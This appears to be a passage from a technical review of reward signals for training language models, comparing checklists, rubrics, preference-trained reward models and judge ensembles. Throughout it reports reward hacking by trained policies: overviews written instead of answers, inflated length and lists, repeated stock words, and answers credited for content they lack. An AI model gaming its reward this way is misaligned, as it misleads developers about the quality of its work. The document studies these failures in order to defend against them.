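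Scoring answers separately can even lower accuracy. In one set of tests in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded the answers. The grader's average accuracy was 64.9% without a rubric and 71.3% when it compared two answers using one, but only 42.1% when it scored each answer alone. Ties may explain much of the drop. In another test, yes-or-no verdicts left 140 of 488 pairs tied. Replacing each verdict with the grader's probability of answering "yes" resolved 98 of those ties correctly and preserved nearly all the choices that were already correct.

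### How checklist feedback works

Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF) uses narrow questions to judge responses to everyday requests. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) started with 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each instruction, four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters wrote answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the answers and listed the ways an answer could fail. It phrased these as yes-or-no requirements and gave each an importance weight from 0 to 100.

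Policies trained with lists of criteria based on candidate answers averaged 78.6 on IFEval, compared with 76.9 for lists based on the instruction alone. A model given only the instruction may do little more than restate it as a list.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model graded every answer on every item from 0 to 100 instead of yes or no, and the team averaged 25 sampled grades to reduce noise. Language models are bad at checking some exact properties of text, such as how often a letter appears, so for these requirements the model also wrote a short program, and the team averaged the program's result (0 or 100) with the grade.

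One instruction was to write a sentence with the word "dense". Its checklist had two items: the text contains the word (weight 100), and the sentence is coherent and grammatical (weight 75). Suppose, with invented grades, that one answer gets 96 from the grader and 100 from the program on the first item, for an average of 98, and gets 80 on the second. Its score is (100 × 98 + 75 × 80) / 175, or 90.3. A more elegant sentence that leaves out the word might get 40 and 0 on the first item, for an average of 20, and 95 on the second, which gives it a score of 52.1.

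RLCF keeps the 40% of answer pairs whose scores differ most on at least one checklist item, marks the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trains the policy with DPO. It therefore uses written criteria to label preference pairs and doesn't test a checklist score as a direct reward. DPO also ignores the size of the score difference.

Under an early version, some policies learned to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The team responded by adding a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist: the answer must address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone.

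### What the checklist comparison shows

Viswanathan and colleagues trained copies of the same policy on labels from several sources. InFoBench measures how many of an instruction's requirements an answer meets. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often an answer to a general request beats one from GPT-4.

| Source of preference labels | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
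|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 77.3 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 76.1 | 75.2 | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Same grader, four fixed criteria | 80.0 | 74.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 76.0 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 78.6 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

The cleanest comparison is with the same grader without a checklist. The model, the number of sampled grades and nearly all of the prompt were the same, so the checklist procedure accounts for the 8.0-point difference on InFoBench. The grader with four fixed criteria (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) also did worse on InFoBench and IFEval, which suggests that criteria should fit the request. To test whether the policy had simply benefited from a larger model's knowledge, the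 team also fine-tuned it on answers written by the 72-billion-parameter model, and its InFoBench score fell to 73.5.

The results against the reward models are less clear. On InFoBench, checklists scored 0.6 points higher than ArmoRM and 2.1 points higher than Skywork. Checklists raised the IFEval average, while both reward models lowered it. Skywork's scores fell in the strict version, which checks the answer exactly as written, but rose slightly in the looser version, which first makes small corrections to the text.

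On FollowBench, which adds constraints to a request step by step, training with checklists raised the share of answers that met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 69.5%. The difference was largest for constraints on content, such as considering inflation when discussing interest rates. On these, the checklist policy scored 66.4%, the starting model 60.0% and the Skywork policy 52.8%.

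Skywork scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, against 36.2 for checklists. It still led by 4.4 points after the adjustment for length, so longer answers do not explain the whole difference. This is roughly what one would expect if checklists teach a policy to follow stated requirements, while preferences also teach it what people like in an ordinary answer.

The paper's title is a broader claim than the experiment supports. Viswanathan and colleagues used both reward models off the shelf, with 27 and 8 billion parameters, while the checklist grader had 72 billion and came from the same Qwen2.5 family as the policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models work worse with policies from another family, which suggests that the difference in family mattered. ArmoRM also learned from attribute ratings, so Skywork was the only test of a preference-trained model. A fairer comparison would train a reward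 model of similar size on preferences for the policy's own answers to these instructions.

Results from a rerun and from a different starting model also limit the claim. *RUBRIC-ARROW* reports a rerun of RLCF that scored 81.5 on InFoBench, up from 76.0 for the starting model. That gain is almost as large as the original one, but RLCF's small lead over Skywork may not be reliable. When Viswanathan and colleagues applied RLCF to the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, it scored 51.7% on FollowBench, compared with 55.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations.

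### Rubrics as direct rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores to reward the policy directly. They wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and trained Qwen2.5-7B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces or discourages each according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If four answers score 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, only the first and last affect training, since they are 1.41 standard deviations below and above the average and the other two are equal to it.

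The main baseline was a grader that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A generic list of criteria for all prompts did worse than rubrics written for each one.

Because the rubrics drew on reference answers, the gain could have come from the references alone. A smaller experiment, with about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, helps to separate the two effects:

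| What the grader had besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and a rubric based on a reference answer helped more than either. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that even their weakest rubric method clearly beat a reference answer, but the gap was very small (32.0% against 31.7%).

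Rubrics also reduced the loss in performance from using a small grader. When a 7-billion-parameter model graded the answers in training, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter grader, the scores were almost identical (25.0% and 24.9%).

None of the baselines was a preference-trained reward model, so the study gives good evidence that a language model grades better with a rubric but doesn't show that rubrics beat human comparisons. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on them. The policy also improved on multiple-choice questions, though by less, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from the match between training and test.

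### Rubrics against a scalar reward model

Jia and colleagues ran the more direct test in 2026. They trained the same 235-billion-parameter policy on the same data, once with a scalar reward model, which gives each answer a single learned score, and once with OpenRS. In OpenRS, a grader receives a new answer and a reference answer drawn at random from the same group, lists the main differences, and derives weighted criteria from them instead of using a fixed rubric. It then rates the new answer against the reference on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better), and the system takes a weighted average. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and ratings of +2, −1 and 0, the new answer gets 4/6, or 0.67. Separate checks add or subtract points for exact requirements such as format.

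OpenRS averaged 71.3 over five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for the scalar reward model. Most of the lead came from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model judges writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. Without that benchmark, the lead was about 1.0 point. IFScale, a test of instruction following, improved from 54.8 to 59.0, while EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell from 82.2 to 81.2. The team doesn't name the scalar reward model, so it is hard to tell how strong a baseline it was.

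A third run used the same principles but scored each answer alone, and averaged 69.4. So about two-thirds of the gain depended on comparing answers. This experiment suggests that comparison and explicit criteria work best together.

The OpenRS study also tests accuracy, and its comparison is fairer than RLCF's in one respect, because both sides use the same 8-billion-parameter model. Skywork's version had been trained on 26 million preference pairs, while OpenRS gave the unmodified model written principles. OpenRS averaged 82.6% over four benchmarks and Skywork 77.6%. OpenRS's lead came from two benchmarks that focus on correct content and sound reasoning. The preference-trained model was still better at predicting people's preferences, scoring higher on RewardBench 2 (78.2% to 75.1%) and on the Chinese-language preference benchmark (76.4% to 73.5%).

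*RUBRIC-ARROW* compares rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller policy that RLCF also used. After GRPO training, the average over IFEval and AlpacaEval was 65.4 with the new rubric-based reward, 63.0 with the preference-trained Skywork and 61.9 with RIFL, another rubric-based reward. Training with Skywork barely changed the IFEval score, so Skywork's losses in the RLCF study may have come from that study's training setup rather than from preference training in general.

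### The cost of grading

A preference-trained model reads an answer once and returns a score, but grading in RLCF took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while training the policy took about three hours. Sampling five grades per item instead of 25 cut grading to 40 hours, with similar results on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistent gains on FollowBench. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the grader ran on 128 processors and scoring took 45% of each training step. They report that overlapping the grading with other work kept the extra time small, but a developer still has to pay for the processors.

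Developers can make rubric scoring faster and less expensive. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes writing a rubric once per prompt and storing it. Each new answer then needs only one yes-or-no check per criterion, and the checks can run in parallel. Smaller trained graders also help. The 8-billion-parameter grader in *RUBRIC-ARROW* processed 100 samples in 28 seconds, while an earlier rubric grader of the same size took 105 seconds. Writing the criteria can be cheap even for long tasks. *CM2* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools over many steps, puts the cost of a checklist at about $0.10 per recorded task.

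Scoring against written criteria almost certainly costs more overall for a developer who can use an existing reward model. But the extra computing may be cheaper for a developer who would otherwise have to collect expert comparisons and keep replacing them as the policy changes.

### Who decides the criteria?

The claim that the developer states what deployment requires is only partly true of these experiments. In RLCF, a language model determined what counted as a failure and how much it mattered, and in Rubrics as Rewards, language models generated most of the criteria. Critics can fairly object that this replaces annotators' preferences with a model's, while the written list makes the result look more objective than it is.

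In Gunjal and colleagues' smaller experiment, rubrics written by people did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, all below the 35.9% with references. So experts may not need to write every criterion, but the criteria have to draw on their knowledge. These results concern medicine, where experts often agree on the main points of a good answer. They provide little evidence about requests on which reasonable people want different things.

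Another approach derives the criteria from people's choices. *OpenRubrics* (2026) compares preferred and rejected answers to derive both firm rules and broader principles, then discards rubrics that don't reproduce the original preference. The resulting reward model beat others of similar size by 8.4%. The grader and rubric writer in *RUBRIC-ARROW* also learned from preference pairs, so its advantage over Skywork is partly due to preference data.

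Jia and colleagues warn that criteria derived this way can inherit annotators' biases. If the annotators like flattery, the list might include a criterion favoring answers that validate the user, but a developer could find and delete it.

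## The case for using both, and whether the two make different errors

One reason to use both is that preference-trained reward models can reward qualities that nobody listed, while written criteria can enforce requirements that annotators overlook. Using both also provides defence in depth against reward hacking. If a policy learns to write answers that the preference-trained model overrates, a grader with a rubric should give those answers low scores, and vice versa.

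### What the argument requires

Suppose that each of two reward models overrates 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, both overrate the same bad answer only 1% of the time. If they always err together, the figure stays at 10% and the second model adds only cost. In between, with p as each model's error rate and φ as the correlation between their errors, the share of bad answers that both overrate is

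p² + φ p(1 − p)

At p = 0.1 and φ = 0.5, the chance that both models fail is 5.5%, so adding the second model brings half the benefit it would if their failures were independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point about alignment techniques in general, and concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

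The case for using both models depends on two conditions. First, the models must make different errors on the answers that training finds, which are not typical answers. If 1% of a policy's possible answers have a fault that leads both models to overrate them, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten such answers, and training favours whichever answers score highest. Second, developers must combine the scores so that the total falls when only one model detects the fault. A simple sum doesn't ensure this, because a faulty answer that gains 4 points from one model and loses 2 from the other still gains 2 points overall.

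### Five reward models with the same faults

The best-known test of the first condition is *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which combined reward models of the same kind. In two of its three tasks, these were preference-trained. At each of three sizes, the researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

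These models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when used to select answers, and two models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 candidates more than half the time.

The team then combined the models in groups of five. In best-of-n sampling for the Reddit task, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run reached 87.3%, and one whose members came from different pretraining runs reached 90%. Models that differ in pretraining seem to make more varied errors than models that differ only in fine-tuning.

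Some faults remained even with the more varied ensembles. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists. In the preference data, about 8% were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than rejected ones. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the source. All five reward models scored these changes as improvements, so averaging them did not help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members' scores differ mostly on answers near the boundary between good and bad in their training data. A policy can move far from that boundary, to answers that every member overrates for the same reason.

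The team also found more reward hacking when it used Google's PaLM 2 as the evaluator than when it used a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the reward model being tested. PaLM 2 had not trained on those comparisons and was only prompted to choose the better answer. An evaluator that shares a reward model's errors will tend to miss them.

Results from a third task in the same study, on factuality, suggest that a different kind of reward may have different faults. The reward models for this task judged only whether the source text supports a summary, and they learned this from labels on individual examples. Policies trained on this reward wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, whereas the preference-trained reward had made summaries longer. The two tasks used different source texts, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but opposite faults like these would support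 the defence-in-depth argument. Ensembles helped little on the factuality task, apparently because every member rewarded saying less.

### How much a second judge is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection averaging provides. They use "judge" for any model that scores answers, and define its error as the difference between its score and the answer's true quality, once all judges are on a common scale. If J judges have the same error variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

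variance of the average error = σ² / J_eff, where J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The effective number of judges, J_eff, is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. Two judges with a correlation ρ of 0.8 are equivalent to 2/1.8, or 1.11, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because J_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 in this case.

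Reward hacking is a matter of search, so the next step is to ask what happens when someone picks the best-scoring of K answers. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the answer's favour. Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the average error and log is the natural logarithm. (The formula leaves out any error that is the same for all answers to a prompt, since it cannot change which one wins.) For 1,000 answers and judges with an error variance of 1, the bound works out as follows:

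| Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number | v | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 1 | 1.0 | 3.72 |
| Two | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.63 |
| Two | 0.8 | 1.11 | 0.9 | 3.53 |

Adding an independent second judge lowers the bound by 29%, but adding one that has a correlation of 0.8 with the first lowers it by only 5%. By the same formula, searching over more answers cancels the benefit, returning the bound to its single-judge value of 3.72 at a million answers if the judges are independent and at about 2,150 if their correlation is 0.8.

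These figures are upper limits. If the errors of 1,000 answers are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest averages about 3.24, below the limit of 3.72. The proof assumes that very large errors are rare. Reinforcement learning can break this assumption, because the policy keeps changing and may reach answers on which the judges are much less reliable.

The assumption of equal variance also matters when one reward model is much weaker than the other. Suppose the second judge's errors are independent of the first's but twice as large, so their variance is 4 instead of 1. The variance of the plain average is then (1 + 4)/4, or 1.25, and the bound rises to 4.16. The developer would have done better with the first judge alone. Giving the weaker judge a smaller weight can avoid this, but the developer has to know which judge is weaker.

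In practice the benefit seems modest. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, where a program could check the result. Averaging five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge. Averaging reduced the overstatement of quality more clearly than it improved the choice of answer. In another test, a panel of four judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

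### Why agreement is weak evidence

Checking whether judges agree can't reveal an error they share. Suppose two judges both give answer A a score of 8 and answer B a score of 6. A may really be better by 2 points, or its true quality may be 5 and both judges overrate it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no analysis of the scores alone can tell them apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any number of judges, since subtracting an amount from true quality and adding it to every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as an expert's assessment, a program that verifies the answer, or results from real use.

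Low disagreement between two judges can accompany higher risk, because positively correlated errors reduce disagreement but make the average score less reliable. If each judge has an error variance of 1, their errors have correlation ρ, and neither is systematically more generous on a given prompt, then the average squared distance of their scores from their mean is (1 − ρ)/2. The variance of their average error is (1 + ρ)/2. When ρ rises from 0 to 0.8, disagreement falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the variance of the average error, which training can exploit, rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

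Disagreement between reward models is still a useful warning sign. Conflicting results from two reward models helped Meta notice that one version of its characters was overoptimised. A large disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but both can be wrong even when they disagree only slightly.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, carry the analysis from selecting answers to training a policy. They start from a standard result: the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

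π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

so an error in the reward enters exponentially. If a reward model overrates an answer by 1 point and β is 0.1, the ideal policy becomes about 22,000 times as likely to give that answer, relative to an equally good answer with a correct score. Averaging with a second reward model that scores both answers correctly halves the error, and the factor falls to about 150. If the second model makes the same error, the factor stays at 22,000.

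Their theorem concerns the average of n reward models drawn independently from one source, such as repeated training runs. As n grows, the true reward of a policy trained on that average approaches the true reward of a policy trained on the source's average score, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The policy therefore performs close to the ideal one when n is large and the source's average score is correct, but averaging does not remove a bias that all the runs share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain Eisenstein's results by such a shared bias.

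The theorem is a good reason to add a different kind of reward model, since more copies of the same kind remove only the random part of the error. But it does not describe how one preference-trained model and one rubric grader would behave together, because they are not repeated draws from one source. The paper also has no experiments on ensembles, so this question needs a direct test.

### Combining preferences and attribute ratings

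In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on Skywork's preference comparisons and another on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. Both started from Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers combined the two scores and used the result in PPO and in best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers. The prompts came from a different dataset, so the material was unfamiliar to the reward models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold standard.

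Under PPO, the gold score rose steadily with the combined reward and ended higher than with two earlier defences against reward hacking, ODIN and GRM. ODIN learns separate scores for quality and length, while GRM also trains the reward model to generate text. In best-of-n sampling, the combination again beat ODIN and GRM but did worse than the ordinary preference-trained model alone.

Zhang and colleagues blame the weakness of the attribute model, which had far less training data. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a judge with errors twice as large makes the average worse. Another possible cause is that a preference-trained score has no natural scale, so even a plain average can give one model much more influence than the other.

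Their main proposal, the joint single and multi-objective reward model (SMORM), puts both scoring layers, or heads, on one shared language model. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, with f as the shared model's internal representation of a prompt and answer:

loss = −log σ( w_S · f(x, y⁺) − w_S · f(x, y⁻) ) + ‖ W_M f(x′, y′) − a ‖²

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second is the squared error in predicting a, the list of attribute ratings for an answer y′ to a prompt x′. These rated examples can come from a different dataset. w_S and W_M are the weights of the two heads. This design clearly outperformed separate models and every other baseline in both PPO and best-of-n sampling.

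It also made each head more accurate. In a related experiment with 40,000 preference pairs and the same 2-billion-parameter starting model, RewardBench scores were as follows:

| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Attribute ratings only | 55.8 |
| Preferences only | 64.2 |
| Three preference-trained models combined | 65.2 |
| Joint training, attribute head | 65.4 |
| Joint training, preference head | 71.0 |

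The attribute-only model scored not far above chance, which is 50. Joint training helped it because the shared model learned from the preference pairs which answers are better overall, which it could not learn well from a small set of ratings. The shared model also learned from the ratings to represent distinctions that a choice between two answers leaves out. The preference head gained most in safety, where its score rose from 66.2 to 81.1.

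The policy results complicate the defence-in-depth argument. When Zhang and colleagues trained both heads but used only the preference head's score as the reward, it worked about as well as averaging the two. So the benefit came from learning from two kinds of label, and a second score during policy training added little.

One of their theorems helps to explain why. It shows that, after joint training, an answer's average attribute score r_M has a minimum that depends on its preference score r_S:

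r_M ≥ c · r_S − ε

where c and ε are constants. A high preference score therefore guarantees a reasonable attribute score, as long as ε is small. The proof assumes that the two kinds of label broadly agree. That agreement is useful for accuracy, but the more closely the heads agree, the less often one can correct the other. Joint training seems to reduce errors by improving the shared representation, and may also make the errors that remain more similar.

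The policy had only 2 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to larger systems. No people judged its answers, and the gold model had itself learned from human preferences. If the attribute ratings corrected a fault common to preference-trained models, the gold model's scores might not have shown the improvement, so the test could understate the value of criteria. But when the reward models started from a 7-billion-parameter model, the ordinary preference-trained model showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts. That left less for a second model to prevent, though SMORM still scored higher.

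Scale also partly explains the attribute model's weakness. With a 7-billion-parameter starting model and a larger set of ratings, the attribute-only version reached 76.3 on RewardBench. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, which used 70 billion parameters, attribute ratings did almost as well as preferences. The best-of-n result is evidence against adding a weak second model, but a well-trained attribute model might not have done the same damage.

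### Different names for similar scores

Even a long list of criteria may contain few independent checks. ArmoRM, the reward model that RLCF used as a baseline, has 19 heads with names such as helpfulness, honesty, safety and verbosity. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes each head as a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model taken from an ordinary preference-trained reward model. The heads can therefore use only the information that preference training had already put into the representation.

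The developers noticed that most of the 19 scores correlated strongly with verbosity. From each of the other scores, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score, chosen to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. A small network then sets the weight of each score based on the prompt.

ArmoRM's heads still overlap in other ways. When it scores 1,600 answers from Anthropic's human preference data, its helpfulness and correctness heads correlate at 0.94, and its safety and honesty heads at 0.86. The 19 heads fall into roughly five groups, and scores within each group tend to rise and fall together.

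Scores can correlate even when errors do not. Correct answers are usually more helpful, and HelpSteer2's human ratings of correctness and helpfulness correlate as closely as the scores do. A better test uses pairs of answers that differ in one quality and are nearly equal in the rest. On HelpSteer2 pairs that differ mainly in verbosity, ArmoRM's verbosity head scores the wordier answer higher 95% of the time, so it does measure verbosity. The helpfulness head is less specific. On 200 pairs that differ mainly in helpfulness, it scores the more helpful answer higher 67% of the time, and the safety head does so 71% of the time. That gap is too small to mean much, but a safety score that tracks helpfulness this well is not a separate check on it.

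A rubric has a similar weakness when a single grader checks every item. Even if the criteria cover different requirements, a bias in the grader can affect all of them. For example, a grader biased toward a confident tone may wrongly pass an answer on accuracy, completeness and safety.

### What is known about shared errors

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how strongly the errors of a preference-trained reward model correlate with those of a rubric grader. This would require answers from a policy in training, scores from both models, and a trustworthy verdict on each answer. The verdicts are needed because two accurate models agree whenever both are right, so raw agreement doesn't show whether they make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares errors directly on multiple-choice questions with known answers, using results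 from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another.

Studies of language models as judges give a rough idea of how much errors might overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, compared 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt. Errors correlated at 0.53 on average between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

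In the earlier example, where each reward model overrates 10% of bad answers, a correlation of 0.53 means that both models overrate the same 5.8% of bad answers, and a correlation of 0.34 means 4.1%. If the same pattern holds for reward models, a developer would benefit somewhat from using a grader from a different model family than the preference-trained model. Eisenstein's results on pretraining also suggest this.

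Judges with different designs may still make many of the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two classifiers that return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers with language models that reason before giving a verdict. They expected the two kinds of judge to make different errors. For each classifier, they took its 84 most confident errors on seven datasets of graded ratings and checked how often three language models gave the same wrong rating. The language models repeated the first classifier's errors 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

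Both kinds of judge graded against the same written criteria, so the study shows that changing the architecture alone does not guarantee different errors. It doesn't show how a model trained on preferences would compare. Some of the apparent errors are also debatable, because among items rated by several people, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the first classifier's 72 confident errors.

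Errors in the reference labels can inflate all of these correlations. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer seems to make the same mistake. Suppose two judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the reference score has its own random error with a variance of 0.5. The reference error enters both measurements, so the judges' errors seem to have a correlation of 0.33 when the true correlation is 0. Afrin and Shihab show that two independent reference scores can remove this effect, but good references are hard to find for open-ended tasks. When they used two judges from different model families as references, the two correlated at 0.42 on mathematics and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

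There is better evidence that overall judgements can detect faults that rubrics miss. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies before and after training on rubrics, using judges with and without the rubric. The two sets agreed on only 27.8% of pairs of responses. In 70.4% of pairs, the judges with the rubric favoured the trained policy while those without it favoured the original. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models for medical consultations. Judges from two model families, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model, one family in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

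Both studies used general language models as judges, not preference-trained reward models, although the judges made the kind of overall choice that preference labels record. A larger uncertainty is that the policies were trained against the rubric alone, so nothing rewarded them for also scoring well with a judge that had no rubric. Training on both scores would push a policy toward answers that both overrate, so disagreement after training on one score probably overstates the protection a combined reward would give.

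### Criteria that target observed faults

A developer does not have to hope that a fixed rubric happens to have different errors from the preference-trained model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, write new criteria during training, aimed at faults that the preference-trained model is rewarding. Their method, Dynalize, keeps that model as the main reward and subtracts half a point for each written penalty that applies:

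reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that the answer triggers)

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores. It looks for habits that recur in the answers that training is reinforcing, and can add one penalty to a list of penalties. A smaller language model checks every answer against the current list. The system removes a penalty when none of the sampled answers triggers it any longer.

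The team tested Dynalize on clinical counselling, with a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences, and on short stories. The policy had 35 billion parameters and trained for 200 steps. Outside benchmarks, which neither reward used, measured quality:

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, preference-trained model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
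| Stories, preference-trained model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the preference-trained model alone, the reward kept rising while quality peaked and then fell. The penalties prevented most of that decline and also raised the peak, so stopping the run without penalties early would not have worked as well. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but Dynalize's lead late in training was about the same (4.05 to 3.59) when Kimi K3 was the grader.

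Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" whatever the prompt. These faults were easy to describe once somebody looked for them. One such reply is harmless, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time cannot detect the repetition, but a language model that reads 32 answers together can. The written criteria therefore add information that the preference-trained model never receives, which is a stronger reason to expect different errors than a difference in training labels.

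Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the preference-trained model itself. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the worse answer showed one of the discovered faults, added them to the original 30,000, and retrained. Accuracy on the test set barely changed (from 78.5% to 78.6%), and the policy still learned to exploit the model, mostly through faults that had not appeared before. This suggests that correcting known errors in a single reward model tends to shift reward hacking to other errors, although the team tried only one round of retraining, on one task.

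Dynalize can only penalize faults that have already appeared in the policy's answers, and it discards a proposed penalty unless the fault occurs in answers to at least two of the 16 sampled prompts. That rule works for verbal habits, which spread quickly, but a rare and serious error, such as dangerous advice to one kind of patient, could stay below the threshold throughout training.

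## What happens when a model is trained hard against a rubric

A policy trained against a rubric can hack its reward in two ways. The grader may credit an answer with something the answer doesn't contain (grader failure), or the grader may judge every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important (a rubric gap). In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured the two problems separately.

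Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Every prompt had its own rubric. Each field had two runs that differed only in the grader. One used GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs much more to run. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same answers against the same rubrics, but their verdicts did not affect training.

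### Credit for things an answer doesn't say

The team's measure of grader failure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three reference judges reject it and 0 otherwise. The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. If a policy gains credit for three criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and all three judges reject only the one worth 6, the rate is 6/20, or 30%. The measure is cautious, since the rate would be 0 if one judge accepted that criterion.

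| Training grader | Field | Agreement with reference judges before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader in medicine, the training score kept rising almost to the end of the run, but the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36. The HealthBench score similarly rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% on HealthBench and stayed close to that level. With the weak grader, the exploitation rate also climbed by about 25 points for larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

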